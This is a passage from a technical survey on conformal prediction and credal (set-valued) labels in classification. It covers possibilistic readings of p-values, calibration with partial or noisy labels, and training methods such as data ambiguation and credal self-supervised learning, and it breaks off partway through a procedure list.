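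The theorem assumes that the credal label contains the true label distribution for almost every input. For Wang and Chau's labels, this means the true probability of the top class must be at least as high as the recorded one. Labels built from annotator frequencies often break this condition, because the lower bound is the observed share, with no margin for sampling error. If the true probability of "cat" is 0.5 and ten people vote, there is a 38% chance that six or more choose it. The label then contains only distributions that give "cat" a probability of at least 0.6, so it excludes the true one. Lowering the bound would make the assumption safer, but it would also raise the penalty. The theorem also treats the credal label as a fixed function of the input, whereas a second group of annotators would produce a different label. Wang and Chau acknowledge that the condition need not hold for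 labels from finitely many annotators or from another network's predictions, and they leave random labels to future work.

Even when the assumption holds, the theorem applies only to the averaged prediction. Wang and Chau state that a separate analysis is needed to determine whether the predicted credal set contains the true distribution. Even with ideal heads, it may not. For example, the label "cat at least 0.5" contains the true distribution (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), but the heads settle at (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and (1, 0, 0). Every mixture of these gives dog and fox the same probability, so the predicted set misses the true distribution no matter how much data is used for training.

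## Theory: conformal p-values read as a possibility distribution

The risk bound for POCC assumes that each credal label contains the true label distribution, but the method cannot ensure this. Conformal p-values seem a natural source of credal labels because they resemble degrees of possibility and already have a coverage guarantee, but that guarantee concerns labels rather than label distributions. *Strong validity, consonance, and conformal prediction* (Cella and Martin, 2020) develops this possibilistic reading and its guarantee for data without inputs, and *Valid inferential models for prediction in supervised learning problems* (Cella and Martin, 2021) extends both to classification.

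### From p-values to a credal set

In the worked example of split conformal prediction, the three classes had p-values of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Cella and Martin treat these as degrees of possibility, so the largest p-value in a group of classes is an upper bound on the group's probability. For all three classes together, this bound is 0.4. But one of the three must be right, so their total probability is 1. No probability distribution satisfies the bound, and the credal set is empty. The largest degree of possibility therefore has to be 1, a condition that Cella and Martin call *consonance*.

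One remedy is to divide all the p-values by the largest, which gives the possibility distribution (1, 0.75, 0.25). Its credal set contains every distribution (q₁, q₂, q₃) that satisfies two inequalities:

- q₃ ≤ 0.25
- q₂ + q₃ ≤ 0.75

In the triangle of distributions, this is a region with corners at (1, 0, 0), (0.75, 0, 0.25), (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75, 0). Class 1 has a probability of at least 0.25, and the other two classes may have probability 0.

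The other remedy is to raise only the largest p-value to 1, which gives (1, 0.3, 0.1). The credal set is much smaller, because class 1 must have a probability of at least 0.7. It even excludes the model's prediction of (0.50, 0.42, 0.08), in which classes 2 and 3 have a combined probability of 0.50, above the permitted maximum of 0.3.

Cella and Martin derive both remedies from random sets. If we draw a level from 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1.0 with equal probability and keep every class whose p-value is at least that level, the probability that the resulting set contains a given class is that class's p-value. In the example, however, the set is empty for every level above 0.4. Dividing by the largest p-value means discarding the empty sets and renormalizing the probabilities of the rest. Raising the largest p-value to 1 means adding the class with the largest p-value to each empty set.

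| Random set | Raw p-values | Divide by the largest | Raise the largest to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes 1, 2 and 3 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Classes 1 and 2 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| Class 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| Empty | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Cella and Martin prefer the second remedy because it never gives larger prediction sets than the first. They compared the two on 214 glass fragments of six types, using half for training and half for testing. At a nominal rate of 95%, both remedies' sets contained the true type 96% of the time, but the sets averaged 3.07 types with the first remedy (division) and 2.73 with the second. A Bayesian regression model's sets averaged 1.71 types but contained the true type only 80% of the time.

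Lienen and colleagues use division when they turn p-values into training labels for unlabelled images. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) bases its uncertainty scores on the tighter remedy.

With either remedy, the prediction set always contains at least one class, so users lose the warning that an empty set gives when no class fits the input well. In the example, the original procedure would return an empty set at an error rate of 0.5. Cella and Martin note that such an input may belong to a class missing from the list. Chau and colleagues point out that a user can still report the largest raw p-value separately.

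### Weak and strong validity

*Weak validity* is Cella and Martin's name for marginal coverage at every error rate α. *Strong validity* concerns the upper probabilities of groups of classes. If Π(A) is the upper probability of a group A and Y is the true class, it requires that

Pr(Π(A) ≤ α and Y is in A) ≤ α

for every group, every α, every number of calibration examples and every exchangeable distribution. In words, it must be rare for a group to get a small upper probability and nevertheless contain the true class. The probability is taken over the calibration data, the new input and its class together.

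Cella and Martin's proof takes two steps.

1. Suppose that Π(A) is at most α and that A contains the true class. Since Π(A) is the largest degree in A, the degree of the true class is also at most α.
2. By the ranking argument for split conformal prediction, the p-value of the true class is at most α with probability at most α.

Rescaling preserves the bound in step 2 because it can only raise a degree. If the adjusted degree of the true class is at most α, then so is its p-value. The raw p-values also satisfy the bound, and rescaling is necessary only to make the credal set non-empty.

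The first step holds no matter when the group is chosen, so the bound also holds for groups picked after seeing the data. Cella and Martin call this *uniform validity* in a later paper. As Chau and colleagues observe, some group with an upper probability of at most α contains the true class exactly when the degree of the true class is at most α. The prediction set misses the true class in exactly the same cases, so for a possibility distribution, strong validity is label coverage restated for groups of classes.

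Cella and Martin show that a procedure with a single predictive distribution generally cannot be strongly valid unless it has access to the true distribution. Suppose the procedure never gives some group of classes a probability above 0.9. In some population that group contains the true class 99% of the time, so at α = 0.9 the undesirable event has probability 0.99, which exceeds α. Upper probabilities can avoid this problem because they can reach 1 for several competing groups at once.

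### A perfect model with credal sets that miss the truth

Strong validity does not guarantee that a credal set probably contains the true label distribution, as an example with two classes shows. Half of all inputs have the true label distribution (0.6, 0.4), and the other half have (0.55, 0.45). The model predicts these distributions exactly. The nonconformity score is one minus the predicted probability, and the calibration set is so large that sampling error is negligible. The p-value of a class is then the share of all cases with a score at least as high as the score of that class.

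| Kind of input | Class | Share of all cases | Score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.300 | 0.40 | 1.000 |
| Second | 1 | 0.275 | 0.45 | 0.700 |
| Second | 2 | 0.225 | 0.55 | 0.425 |
| First | 2 | 0.200 | 0.60 | 0.200 |

For the first kind of input, the possibilities are (1, 0.2) and need no adjustment. The credal set contains only distributions that give class 2 a probability of at most 0.2. The true probability is 0.4, so the conformal step produces a set that excludes the true distribution, even though the model predicted that distribution exactly.

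For the second kind of input, the p-values are (0.7, 0.425). Division gives (1, 0.607), whose credal set contains the true distribution. The tighter remedy, which Cella and Martin prefer, gives (1, 0.425), whose credal set excludes the true distribution because the second label's true probability is 0.45. The credal set therefore contains the true distribution for half of the inputs with division and for none with the tighter remedy.

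Label coverage still matches its target exactly. At α = 0.2, the prediction set for the first kind of input contains only class 1 and is correct 60% of the time. The set for the second kind contains both classes and is always correct, so average coverage is 80%, as required.

Strong validity also holds. Class 2 has an upper probability of at most 0.2 only for inputs of the first kind, and inputs of the first kind that belong to class 2 make up 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of all cases. The guarantee limits this share of all cases, but not the probability of class 2 given an input of the first kind, which is 0.4. Cella and Martin say that strong validity implies that, among the cases where a group's upper probability is small, its true probability cannot be any bigger on average. This overstates the guarantee, since the average among those cases in this example is 0.4.

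The difference matters to anyone who acts on the bounds. In the betting interpretation that Cella and Martin adopt, the upper probability of a group is the lowest price at which someone would sell a bet that pays 1 if the true class is in the group. A seller who charges 0.2 for bets on class 2 when the input is of the first kind pays out 40% of the time and loses 0.2 per bet on average. Cella and Martin prove that strong validity rules out a *sure loss*, meaning prices so inconsistent that an opponent can profit whatever happens. It does not protect the seller from an opponent who bets only on inputs for which the price is too low.

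Changing the score moves the problem from the first kind of input to the second. The alternative score, which adds up the class probabilities from the highest down, gives 0.60 and 1.00 for the first kind and 0.55 and 1.00 for the second. The first kind now has p-values of (0.725, 0.425), and either remedy gives a set that contains the truth. The second kind has p-values of (1, 0.425), which give a set that excludes the truth.

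Calibrating separately for each kind of input solves the problem here. The possibilities become (1, 0.4) and (1, 0.45), so each credal set contains its true distribution, but only on the boundary, with no margin for sampling error. This approach also requires knowing the two kinds beforehand.

Cella and Martin do not claim that their credal sets cover label distributions. They distinguish strong validity from a condition that Denœux proposed in 2006. His condition requires that, with probability at least 1 − α, the upper probability of every group is at least its true probability given the data and the input. Equivalently, the credal set must contain the true label distribution with probability at least 1 − α, which does not hold in the example.

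### From a credal set back to a prediction set

For a single distribution, a *highest density region* is the smallest set of outcomes with a chosen probability, such as 80%. For a credal set, an *imprecise highest density region* is the smallest set of outcomes that has at least the chosen probability under every distribution in the credal set. In *Conformal Prediction Regions are Imprecise Highest Density Regions*, Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) prove that the imprecise highest density region of a credal set built from conformal p-values is the original conformal prediction set.

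For the possibilities (1, 0.3, 0.1), the lowest probability that any member of the credal set gives to a group is as follows:

- 0.7 for class 1 alone, and also for classes 1 and 3
- 0.9 for classes 1 and 2
- 0 for any group without class 1
- 1 for all three classes

At α = 0.2, the smallest group of classes with a guaranteed probability of at least 0.8 consists of classes 1 and 2, the same as the original prediction set. With the possibilities (1, 0.75, 0.25), classes 1 and 2 have a guaranteed probability of only 0.75, so the region contains all three classes. The conformal set for the rescaled degrees also contains all three, since each degree exceeds 0.2, so both sets are larger than the original.

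When there are finitely many classes, the lowest probability of a set of classes is one minus the largest possibility degree outside it. This probability is at least 1 − α exactly when every class outside the set has a degree of at most α. The smallest such set consists of the classes with degrees above α, which is how conformal prediction defines its prediction set.

Caprio and colleagues state the result for full conformal prediction on data without inputs. They assume that the observations are exchangeable, that all of them follow one fixed distribution (so there is no distribution shift), and that the degrees are consonant. The short argument above uses only consonance. The other two assumptions matter for the claim that the region contains the true outcome at the nominal rate.

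Their definition also requires the lowest probability to equal 1 − α, which is usually impossible with a finite list of classes. In the example, no group has a lowest probability of exactly 0.8. Chau and colleagues require only that the group's lowest probability is at least 1 − α and that no smaller group inside it reaches that level. With this weaker definition, they prove the result for split conformal prediction with finitely many classes.

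Chau and colleagues also prove a converse that explains the two-kinds example. A distribution belongs to the conformal credal set for an input exactly when, for every α, it gives the input's prediction set a probability of at least 1 − α. So the credal set contains the true label distribution exactly when the prediction sets for that input have conditional coverage of at least 1 − α for every α. For the first kind of input, the set at α = 0.2 had a conditional coverage of 60%, below the required 80%, so the true distribution had to lie outside the credal set.

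Marginal coverage of labels therefore does not imply coverage of label distributions. If a procedure guaranteed that its credal set contained the true label distribution at every input, for every data distribution, it would have conditional coverage. When inputs vary continuously, the known limits on conditional coverage imply that such a procedure would be uninformative.

### When there are no inputs

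Caprio and colleagues nevertheless infer that the conformal credal set contains the true distribution. They rely on Martin's result that the conformal upper probability is the narrowest consonant upper bound on the true distribution. Their setting has no inputs, so marginal and conditional coverage are the same, and the inference is correct with unlimited data. The degree of a class is then the total probability of all classes that score at least as high. In any group of classes, the lowest-scoring member has the largest degree, and that total includes every class in the group. The group's probability therefore cannot exceed its largest degree.

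With finite data, the inference fails even there. Suppose that 100 independent observations come from two classes with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, and that the score is one minus the observed frequency. If the rarer class appears m times, its possibility degree is (m + 1)/101. The credal set excludes the true distribution whenever m is 24 or less, which happens about 46% of the time. This is consistent with the coverage guarantee, which averages over all the data sets that could have arisen, whereas a credal set is computed from one of them. If the guarantee applied to every distribution for a single data set, the credal set would contain every distribution and so be uninformative.

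The standard way in imprecise probability to ensure that a credal set contains the true conditional distribution is to start from a set of joint distributions that contains the true one and condition each of them on the data. Cella and Martin prove that the resulting upper probabilities are strongly valid. But if exchangeability is the only assumption, the starting set is so large that conditioning gives practically the set of all distributions. Zaffalon's classifier avoids this by limiting its set of priors with the constant s.

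Conformal prediction starts from equally weak assumptions and still produces informative credal sets. Caprio and colleagues find this peculiar, and conjecture that it happens because conformal prediction satisfies only part of Walley's requirements for coherent probabilities. The two examples above suggest that part of the explanation is simpler. The conformal set can be smaller because it doesn't have to contain the true distribution.

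### Objections to consonance

Caprio and colleagues also criticize the shape that consonance forces on the credal set. In their example, 100 observations consist of 20 As, 30 Bs and 50 Cs, and the possibility degrees of A, B and C are 21/101, 51/101 and 1. The credal set therefore includes the distribution that gives C a probability of 1, although half of the observations were As or Bs. The true distribution is not at the centre of the set, so the set's position gives little information about where the true distribution lies.

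This also undermines a common measure of aleatoric uncertainty, the lowest entropy of any distribution in the credal set. Every consonant credal set contains a distribution that puts all its mass on one class and so has zero entropy. The measure is therefore always zero for these sets, even for a fair coin.

The size of the set is no better as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Chau and colleagues show that this size, the largest total variation distance between two members, equals the second-largest degree. The set shrinks to a single point only if that degree is zero, and the point is then a corner of the triangle, so a conformal credal set can never consist of just (0.6, 0.4), even when the learner knows that distribution exactly. In the two-kinds example nothing remains to be learned, yet the set has size 0.2 without division and 0.607 with it. Chau and colleagues therefore interpret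 the size as total uncertainty, which combines randomness in the class with model error and the limits of the calibration data.

Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*. They say that Cella and Martin must assume consonance in addition to exchangeability, and present their own construction as needing only exchangeability. Cella and Martin had already answered a version of this objection in 2021, arguing that forcing the largest degree to 1 is "not an ad hoc strategy" because it corresponds to a legitimate operation on random sets.

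On this narrower point, Cella and Martin have the better case. Anyone can impose consonance on any list of p-values, so it is not an assumption about the data, and once it is imposed, strong validity follows from exchangeability. The drawbacks are that imposing it distorts the shape of the possibility distribution and rules out empty sets.

The construction of Caprio, Stutz and their co-authors guarantees that the credal set contains the label distribution at a chosen rate, a guarantee that rescaled p-values do not offer. But it requires exchangeable pairs of inputs and label distributions, so every calibration example must come with a distribution instead of a single class. Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, therefore distinguish the two approaches and attribute coverage of label distributions only to methods calibrated on such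 data.

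## Conformal calibration when the calibration labels are partial or wrong

Few data sets come with a label distribution for every example, and some don't even have one reliable class for each. Javanmardi and colleagues (2023) extend split conformal prediction to calibration examples with partial labels. They also train the classifier on partial labels, and assume that the true class is always among the candidate classes.

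### Four ways to score a candidate set

Suppose a calibration example has two candidate labels with predicted probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2. If the nonconformity score is one minus the predicted probability, the labels score 0.3 and 0.8. Javanmardi and colleagues compare four main rules for what to enter in the list of calibration scores.

| Rule | Entry for this example |
|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.8 |
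| Mean | 0.55 |
| Minimum | 0.3 |
| All | 0.3 and 0.8 |

The rest of the procedure stays the same.

The maximum rule keeps the coverage guarantee regardless of how the false candidates arose. Since the true class is among the candidates, the largest candidate score is at least the score of the true class. Raising some numbers in a list cannot lower its k-th smallest value, so the threshold is at least as high as the one the true labels would have given. The prediction sets therefore contain every class that ordinary conformal prediction would have included, and those ordinary sets contain the true class with probability at least 1 − α.

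The same argument works in reverse for the minimum rule. The smallest candidate score is never above the true label's score, so neither the threshold nor the coverage can exceed what the true labels would have given. Using this rule means trusting the classifier to pick the right candidate in each calibration example.

The mean rule is valid if, in every calibration example, the classifier gives the true class a probability of at least one divided by the number of candidates. The candidates' probabilities add up to at most 1, so their average cannot exceed that fraction, and the mean score cannot fall below the true class's score. In the example above, the condition holds if the true class is the one with probability 0.7. If the other class is true, the mean score is 0.55, which is below the correct score of 0.8.

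For the "all" rule, Javanmardi and colleagues require α to be at most 1/4 and at most (n + K)/(K(n + 1)), where n is the number of calibration examples and K the number of classes. With many examples, the second limit is close to 1/K. They also require the threshold computed from the true labels to be at most 0.5. The classifier then gives the true class a probability of at least 0.5 in a fraction of about 1 − α of the calibration examples. False candidates in those examples score at least 0.5, so they tend to raise the threshold. False candidates in the remaining examples may lower it, but the limits on α are meant to keep them from outweighing the others.

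The proof also relies on an unstated assumption that each of the well-classified examples has at least one false candidate. Suppose there are ten classes and 1,000 calibration examples. The classifier is right on 905 of them, and each of these has a single, correct label. On the other 95 it is confidently wrong, and the label contains the true class and the predicted one. At α = 0.1, the 95 false candidates add 95 very low scores, and the threshold drops from the 901st smallest true score to the 892nd. Coverage falls to 89.1%, slightly below the 90% target, even though all the stated conditions hold, so the theorem needs the extra assumption.

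The conditions for the mean rule and the "all" rule concern the probability of the hidden true class, so nobody can check them from partially labelled data.

### Coverage and set size in the experiments

Javanmardi and colleagues tested the rules at a target coverage of 90% on three ten-class image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Kuzushiji-MNIST (cursive Japanese characters) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). These datasets have precise labels, so they added false candidates in two ways. In random contamination, they added each wrong class to the candidate set with probability 0.1 or 0.7, and if this added none, they added one at random. In input-dependent contamination, they used a separate classifier to determine how plausible each wrong class was for the image. They always added the most plausible wrong class, and were more likely to add each of the others the more plausible it was.

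They also used five datasets whose labels were already ambiguous. In Yahoo!News, for example, the candidate labels for a face are the names in the photograph's caption. The table gives coverage and average set size for some of the results.

| Data (number of classes) | Maximum | All | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuzushiji-MNIST (10), random, 0.1 | 100%, 9.4 | 100%, 8.8 | 92%, 1.0 | 79%, 0.8 |
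| Kuzushiji-MNIST (10), random, 0.7 | 100%, 9.8 | 100%, 9.4 | 90%, 1.4 | 74%, 0.8 |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST (10), input-dependent | 100%, 6.5 | 100%, 5.1 | 87%, 1.1 | 76%, 0.8 |
| Lost (16) | 100%, 13.3 | 99%, 10.7 | 88%, 1.9 | 86%, 1.6 |
| MSRCv2 (23) | 99%, 21.4 | 97%, 18.2 | 66%, 2.9 | 63%, 2.2 |
| Soccer Player (171) | 99%, 150 | 98%, 138 | 75%, 20.7 | 73%, 16.1 |
| Yahoo!News (219) | 99%, 123 | 99%, 48 | 87%, 2.9 | 84%, 2.5 |

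The maximum rule reaches its coverage target by returning nearly every class. An accurate classifier gives a random false candidate a probability close to zero, so the largest score in each candidate set is close to 1, and so is the threshold. Improving the classifier therefore makes the prediction sets even larger. The prediction sets are smaller under input-dependent contamination because the false candidates are more plausible and have lower scores.

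The "all" rule's coverage stayed at or above 97% even where its conditions fail, but the sets were too large to be of much use. With 13 or more classes, the limit on α is below the 0.1 used here, and on the five ambiguous collections the classifiers were right on only 49% to 74% of test examples.

Under random contamination, the mean rule achieved at least 90% coverage on all three image collections, with sets of 1.0 to 1.4 classes on average. Its coverage fell below 90% on all five ambiguous collections. Coverage was lowest on MSRCv2 and Soccer Player, where the classifier was right only about half the time and probably often gave the true class less than the required probability.

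Javanmardi and colleagues also tried weighted averages of the minimum and maximum, and suggest that a well-chosen weight might give sets that are both small and valid. But choosing the weight requires knowing the coverage, which requires precise labels, and anyone who has those can use ordinary conformal prediction. With 500 precisely labelled examples and a 90% target, the coverage of a given threshold has a standard deviation of only 1.3 percentage points.

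Hagos and Lundström (2025), in *Least-Ambiguous Multi-Label Classifier*, classify images and texts that have several correct labels at once. Their training examples show only one of the correct labels, but their calibration examples show all of them. For each label, they set a threshold at the 1 − α quantile of the classifier's confidence on calibration examples that have the label, and keep only predictions above it. Conformal prediction would use the α quantile, since high confidence means low nonconformity. At α = 0.1 their rule would discard about 90% of correct labels. They use α = 0.5, where the two quantiles coincide and the rule discards about half. They expect at least a fraction 1 − α of the retained predictions to be correct, but this does not follow, because they set the threshold without using examples that lack the label.

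### Covering a compatible label instead

The maximum rule produces large sets mostly because of its guarantee. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2022) prove in *Predictive Inference with Weak Supervision* that any procedure calibrated only on candidate sets must produce similarly large sets if it guarantees coverage of the true class without further assumptions. The true class of every example could be the candidate that the procedure is least likely to include. The recorded candidate sets would be the same, so the procedure would behave as before, and its guarantee must still hold. It must therefore include even this candidate with probability at least 1 − α, averaged over examples.

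With random contamination at 0.1, a prediction set that leaves out r of the ten classes excludes at least one of the new example's candidates with probability at least r/10. At a 90% target, a procedure can therefore leave out at most one class on average, so its sets must average at least nine. The maximum rule averaged between 9.2 and 10.0 classes on the three image collections, so no other rule with the same guarantee could have produced much smaller sets.

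Cauchois and colleagues instead target *weak coverage*. This requires only that, with probability 1 − α, the prediction set contains at least one label compatible with the weak supervision, here at least one candidate. The minimum rule achieves exactly this, because a prediction set contains a candidate whenever the smallest candidate score is at or below the threshold, and the smallest scores of the calibration and test examples are exchangeable. The rule is therefore valid for the weaker target whatever the classifier, even though it fails to cover the true class.

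Weak coverage is enough when any compatible answer serves the purpose. Cauchois and colleagues give the example of a shop deciding which shaving creams to stock. Each customer reveals only a favourite, and the shop needs to carry that one, however the customer ranks the others. Similarly, a search user may care only about the first few documents. In an experiment on ranking documents by relevance, ordinary conformal prediction with full rankings could not produce sets of fewer than 100 rankings for more than eight documents. With weak coverage, most sets stayed below 100 rankings for up to about 15 documents, but with many documents they almost never contained the complete true ranking.

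Weak coverage is not enough for a diagnosis, because if a doctor has narrowed a case down to two diseases, a prediction set that contains only the wrong one still counts as a success. Vaguer labels also make weak coverage easier to achieve. Cauchois and colleagues show this by predicting the Democratic vote share in US counties in 2016, using intervals around the true share as weak labels. As these intervals widened, the predicted intervals became shorter and weak coverage rose, but coverage of the true share fell.

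### Letting the classifier choose the calibration label

Gong, Bisht and Xu (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Partial Label Learning*, calibrate on the candidate to which the classifier gives the highest probability, and claim that the resulting prediction sets cover the true class at the usual rate. With their score, which adds up probabilities from the highest down, this is equivalent to the minimum rule. Their proof assumes that the calibration label is the true class, except for a fixed probability that it is replaced by a random wrong class. Such replacements would tend to raise the scores. But the most probable candidate never scores higher than the true class, so choosing a wrong candidate lowers the score or leaves it unchanged. The guarantee therefore fails, and the coverage of 63% to 90% that Javanmardi and colleagues measured for the minimum rule shows how large the shortfall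 can be.

Gong and colleagues rate methods with smaller prediction sets as better. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class photograph dataset, sets from one training method shrank from 2.96 classes to 1.06 as the probability of adding each wrong class to the label rose from 0.1 to 0.9. More ambiguous labels should not make predictions more certain. At 0.9, a label contains about nine of the ten classes, so the calibration label is almost always the class the classifier ranks highest, and calibration proceeds as if the classifier were nearly perfect.

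Fuchs and Kalinke (2025), in *Partial-Label Learning with Conformal Candidate Cleaning*, also calibrate on the classifier's own predictions, but correct for its mistakes. They use the resulting sets to delete unlikely candidates from the training labels before the next round of training. Their guarantee is much weaker than that of ordinary conformal prediction. It requires that the family of models contain the true class probabilities and that training converge to them. In their analysis, the bound on the classifier's average error shrinks at best with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving it takes at least 16 times as much data.

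### Wrong labels usually make the sets too large

A wrong label, unlike a partial one, excludes the true class, so even the maximum rule loses its guarantee. Yet Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) argue in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* that such errors usually do not harm coverage. They used CIFAR-10H, which contains 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, each labeled by about 50 annotators. They calibrated on one annotator's answers, which differed from the majority in about 5% of images, and tested whether the prediction sets contained the majority's answer. At a target of 90%, coverage was about 93%, and the sets were larger than those calibrated on majority labels.

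The nine calibration scores from the first worked example show why. At α = 0.3, the threshold was the seventh smallest score, 0.50, and the prediction set contained only class 1. Suppose the calibration example with the lowest score, 0.05, is now given a wrong label, and the classifier assigns that label a probability of 0.03. Its score rises to 0.97, so the seventh smallest score becomes 0.60, and class 2, with a score of 0.58, enters the set.

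A short calculation shows the size of the effect for uniform noise. Suppose a random class replaces each label with probability β, where the random class may happen to be the right one. A random class belongs to a set of m out of K classes with probability m/K. With plenty of calibration data, the share of noisy scores at or below any threshold is therefore

(1 − β) × coverage of the true class + β × average set size / K.

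Ordinary calibration sets this share to 0.9. With β = 0.05, ten classes and an average set size of 1.2, the true coverage is (0.9 − 0.006)/0.95, or 94%. In a simulation with ten classes and 5% random errors, Einbinder and colleagues measured about the same coverage. They prove that coverage holds under uniform noise if the classifier ranks the classes correctly, or if it gives the exact probabilities of the noisy labels. By the formula above, it is enough that the average set contains at most 90% of the classes.

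### When wrong labels break coverage

Coverage falls when errors make the labels easier to predict. Einbinder and colleagues simulated this by relabelling examples of the rarest classes as the most frequent class, and coverage dropped below 90%. They note that this could happen in medicine, where annotators may record a rare abnormality as normal.

Suppose that 80% of scans are normal, 20% show a subtle abnormality, and annotators record three quarters of the abnormal scans as normal. A classifier that learns these labels perfectly gives "normal" a probability of 1 for normal scans and 0.75 for abnormal ones. Of the calibration scores, 80% are 0, 15% are 0.25 and 5% are 0.75. At α = 0.1 the threshold is 0.25, but "abnormal" never scores below 0.75, so every prediction set contains only "normal". Coverage of the true label is 80%, because the sets are wrong for every abnormal scan.

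In this example, a separate threshold for each recorded class solves the problem. All scans with the label "abnormal" have a score of 0.75, so the threshold for that class is 0.75, and "abnormal" enters the set for every abnormal scan. Sesia, Wang and Tong (2023), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, analyse this class-by-class calibration. They show that the coverage for class k differs from its target by the average value of

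Δₖ(t) = Fₖ(t) − F̃ₖ(t),

apart from the usual small excess. Here t is the threshold, Fₖ(t) is the share of true members of class k whose score for k is at most t, and F̃ₖ(t) is the same share among the examples with the label k.

For instance, suppose that 90% of the examples labelled "cat" are cats and 10% are dogs, and that the threshold admits 90% of these examples. If it admits 30% of the dogs, it must admit 97% of the cats, so coverage for cats is 97%. That coverage could fall below 90% only if the classifier rated the mislabelled dogs as more cat-like than the cats. Sesia and colleagues prove that coverage does not fall below the target if errors depend only on the true class and if, for every class, its members tend to have lower scores for that class than members of any other class do. But they note that it is unclear how to check the condition on the scores in practice.

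### Correcting for noise of a known kind

If the noise rate is known, the formula for uniform noise can also be used to correct the threshold, because true coverage is its only unknown. In the example with β = 0.05 and an average set size of 1.2, sets with 90% true coverage contain a share 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.006 = 0.861 of the noisy labels. The threshold should therefore be near the 86th percentile of the noisy scores instead of the 90th. Penso and Goldberger (2024), in *A Conformal Prediction Score that is Robust to Label Noise*, also use the noise rate to estimate the scores that clean labels would give. On several medical image datasets, their method produced much smaller sets than earlier methods and kept the required coverage.

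Sesia and colleagues handle noise that varies between classes. Their method requires a matrix with the probability of each true class given each recorded class. Inverting the matrix recovers the score distributions of the true classes, and hence Δₖ. They then add a safety margin for estimation error, which guarantees coverage for every class, even if the classifier is poor. With ten classes, 10% random labels and 100 calibration examples per class, the margin is about 0.10, the entire error rate that a 90% target allows. With 10,000 examples per class, it is about 0.01. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) reports that such guarantees become ineffective when there are many classes, and derives one that remains useful. In its experiments, the corrected methods reached the required coverage even without a margin, so the margins are probably much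 larger than necessary.

Einbinder and colleagues describe a cruder correction that requires only an upper bound on how far the noisy labels' distribution is from the true one. The user runs the procedure at an error rate of approximately α minus this bound, so a 90% target with a 5% bound means calibrating for 95%. (The 2022 version of their paper adds the bound instead, which would reduce coverage further.) Under ordinary noise the sets are already too large, and this correction makes them larger.

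In most applications, someone has to estimate the noise rate, which again takes some clean labels, but the rate is known when labels are randomized on purpose to protect privacy, as in *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (2025). Corrections also exist for *online* conformal prediction, which adjusts the threshold after each new label. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that uniform noise makes the online prediction sets needlessly large too, and that updating the threshold with a modified loss function removes the excess.

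Except for the cruder correction that Einbinder and colleagues describe, these methods assume that label errors are independent of the input given the true class. But annotators are more likely to mistake a dog for a cat in a blurred photograph, where the classifier is likely to make the same mistake. The wrong label then has a low score, whereas the right one would have had a high score. Such errors can lower the threshold even when each class is calibrated separately, and a correction designed for uniform noise would lower it further.

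## Training experiments: what imprecise labels do for accuracy and calibration

Wrong labels can do more harm in training than in calibration, because a large network can memorize them. Lienen and Hüllermeier (2023), in *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation*, trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with a quarter of the labels corrupted. Early in training, the network classified most of the mislabelled images correctly, because the clean examples dominated the loss. After fitting those, it began to reproduce the wrong labels.

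Less precise labels might prevent this and might also reduce overconfidence. The fairest test changes only the form of the label and keeps the network, data and training schedule fixed. Few published experiments fully meet this standard.

### Adding the network's guess to the label

Lienen and Hüllermeier's remedy, *data ambiguation*, exploits the early phase of training. Older correction methods replace a suspicious label with the network's own prediction, which is risky while those predictions are still poor. Data ambiguation keeps the recorded label as fully possible and treats any class whose predicted probability reaches a threshold as fully possible too. All other classes get a small degree of possibility, and training uses the optimistic loss.

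Suppose a photograph of a dog is wrongly labeled "cat", the threshold is 0.75 and the small degree is 0.05. If the network gives cat 0.30, dog 0.60 and fox 0.10, dog is below the threshold, so the label requires a probability of at least 0.95 for cat. The loss is 0.96, not much less than the 1.20 for a hard label. If the network gives cat 0.15, dog 0.80 and fox 0.05, dog is above the threshold, so both cat and dog are fully possible. The loss is then zero, compared with 1.90 for a hard label. The method therefore protects against a wrong label only if the network becomes confident of the right class before it memorizes the wrong one.

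The rule cannot distinguish a wrong label from a wrong prediction. If the photograph really shows a cat but the network is 80% sure it shows a dog, the loss is also zero, so the correct label has no effect. The method works if the label is wrong in most cases where the network confidently disagrees with it. That is plausible when a quarter of the labels are wrong, but less so in a clean data set with a few unusual photographs of cats. On image collections with artificial and real label noise, Lienen and Hüllermeier found the method effective at detecting and correcting wrong labels.

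### Labels for unlabelled images

Credal self-supervised learning (CSSL), Lienen and Hüllermeier's 2021 method for mostly unlabelled images, is a form of *self-training*, in which the network learns from labels it produces itself, called pseudo-labels. The network can reinforce its own mistakes this way, so the form of the pseudo-label matters. FixMatch, a widely used method, takes the most probable class as a hard label when the network is confident enough. CSSL instead uses a relaxed label that gives all the other classes the same degree, which depends on the network's confidence, the overall class frequencies and earlier predictions.

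Lienen and colleagues compared CSSL and FixMatch in 2023, using the same software framework and tuning each method separately. CSSL was more accurate in seven of ten settings and had a lower ECE in eight. With 40 labelled images from CIFAR-10, for example, its accuracy was 91.7% against 87.1% for FixMatch, and its ECE was 0.079 against 0.136. Besides the form of the label, the methods differ in that CSSL also uses class frequencies and FixMatch ignores images on which the network has low confidence.

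CSSL sets the degrees by a rule of thumb, so the credal labels are too small if the network is overconfident. Conformal credal self-supervised learning (CCSSL), which Lienen and colleagues introduced in the same study, takes the degrees from conformal p-values instead.

1. Set aside a tenth, a quarter or half of the labelled images as a calibration set.
2. At each step, draw 32 of the remaining labelled images and compute the usual cross-entropy loss.
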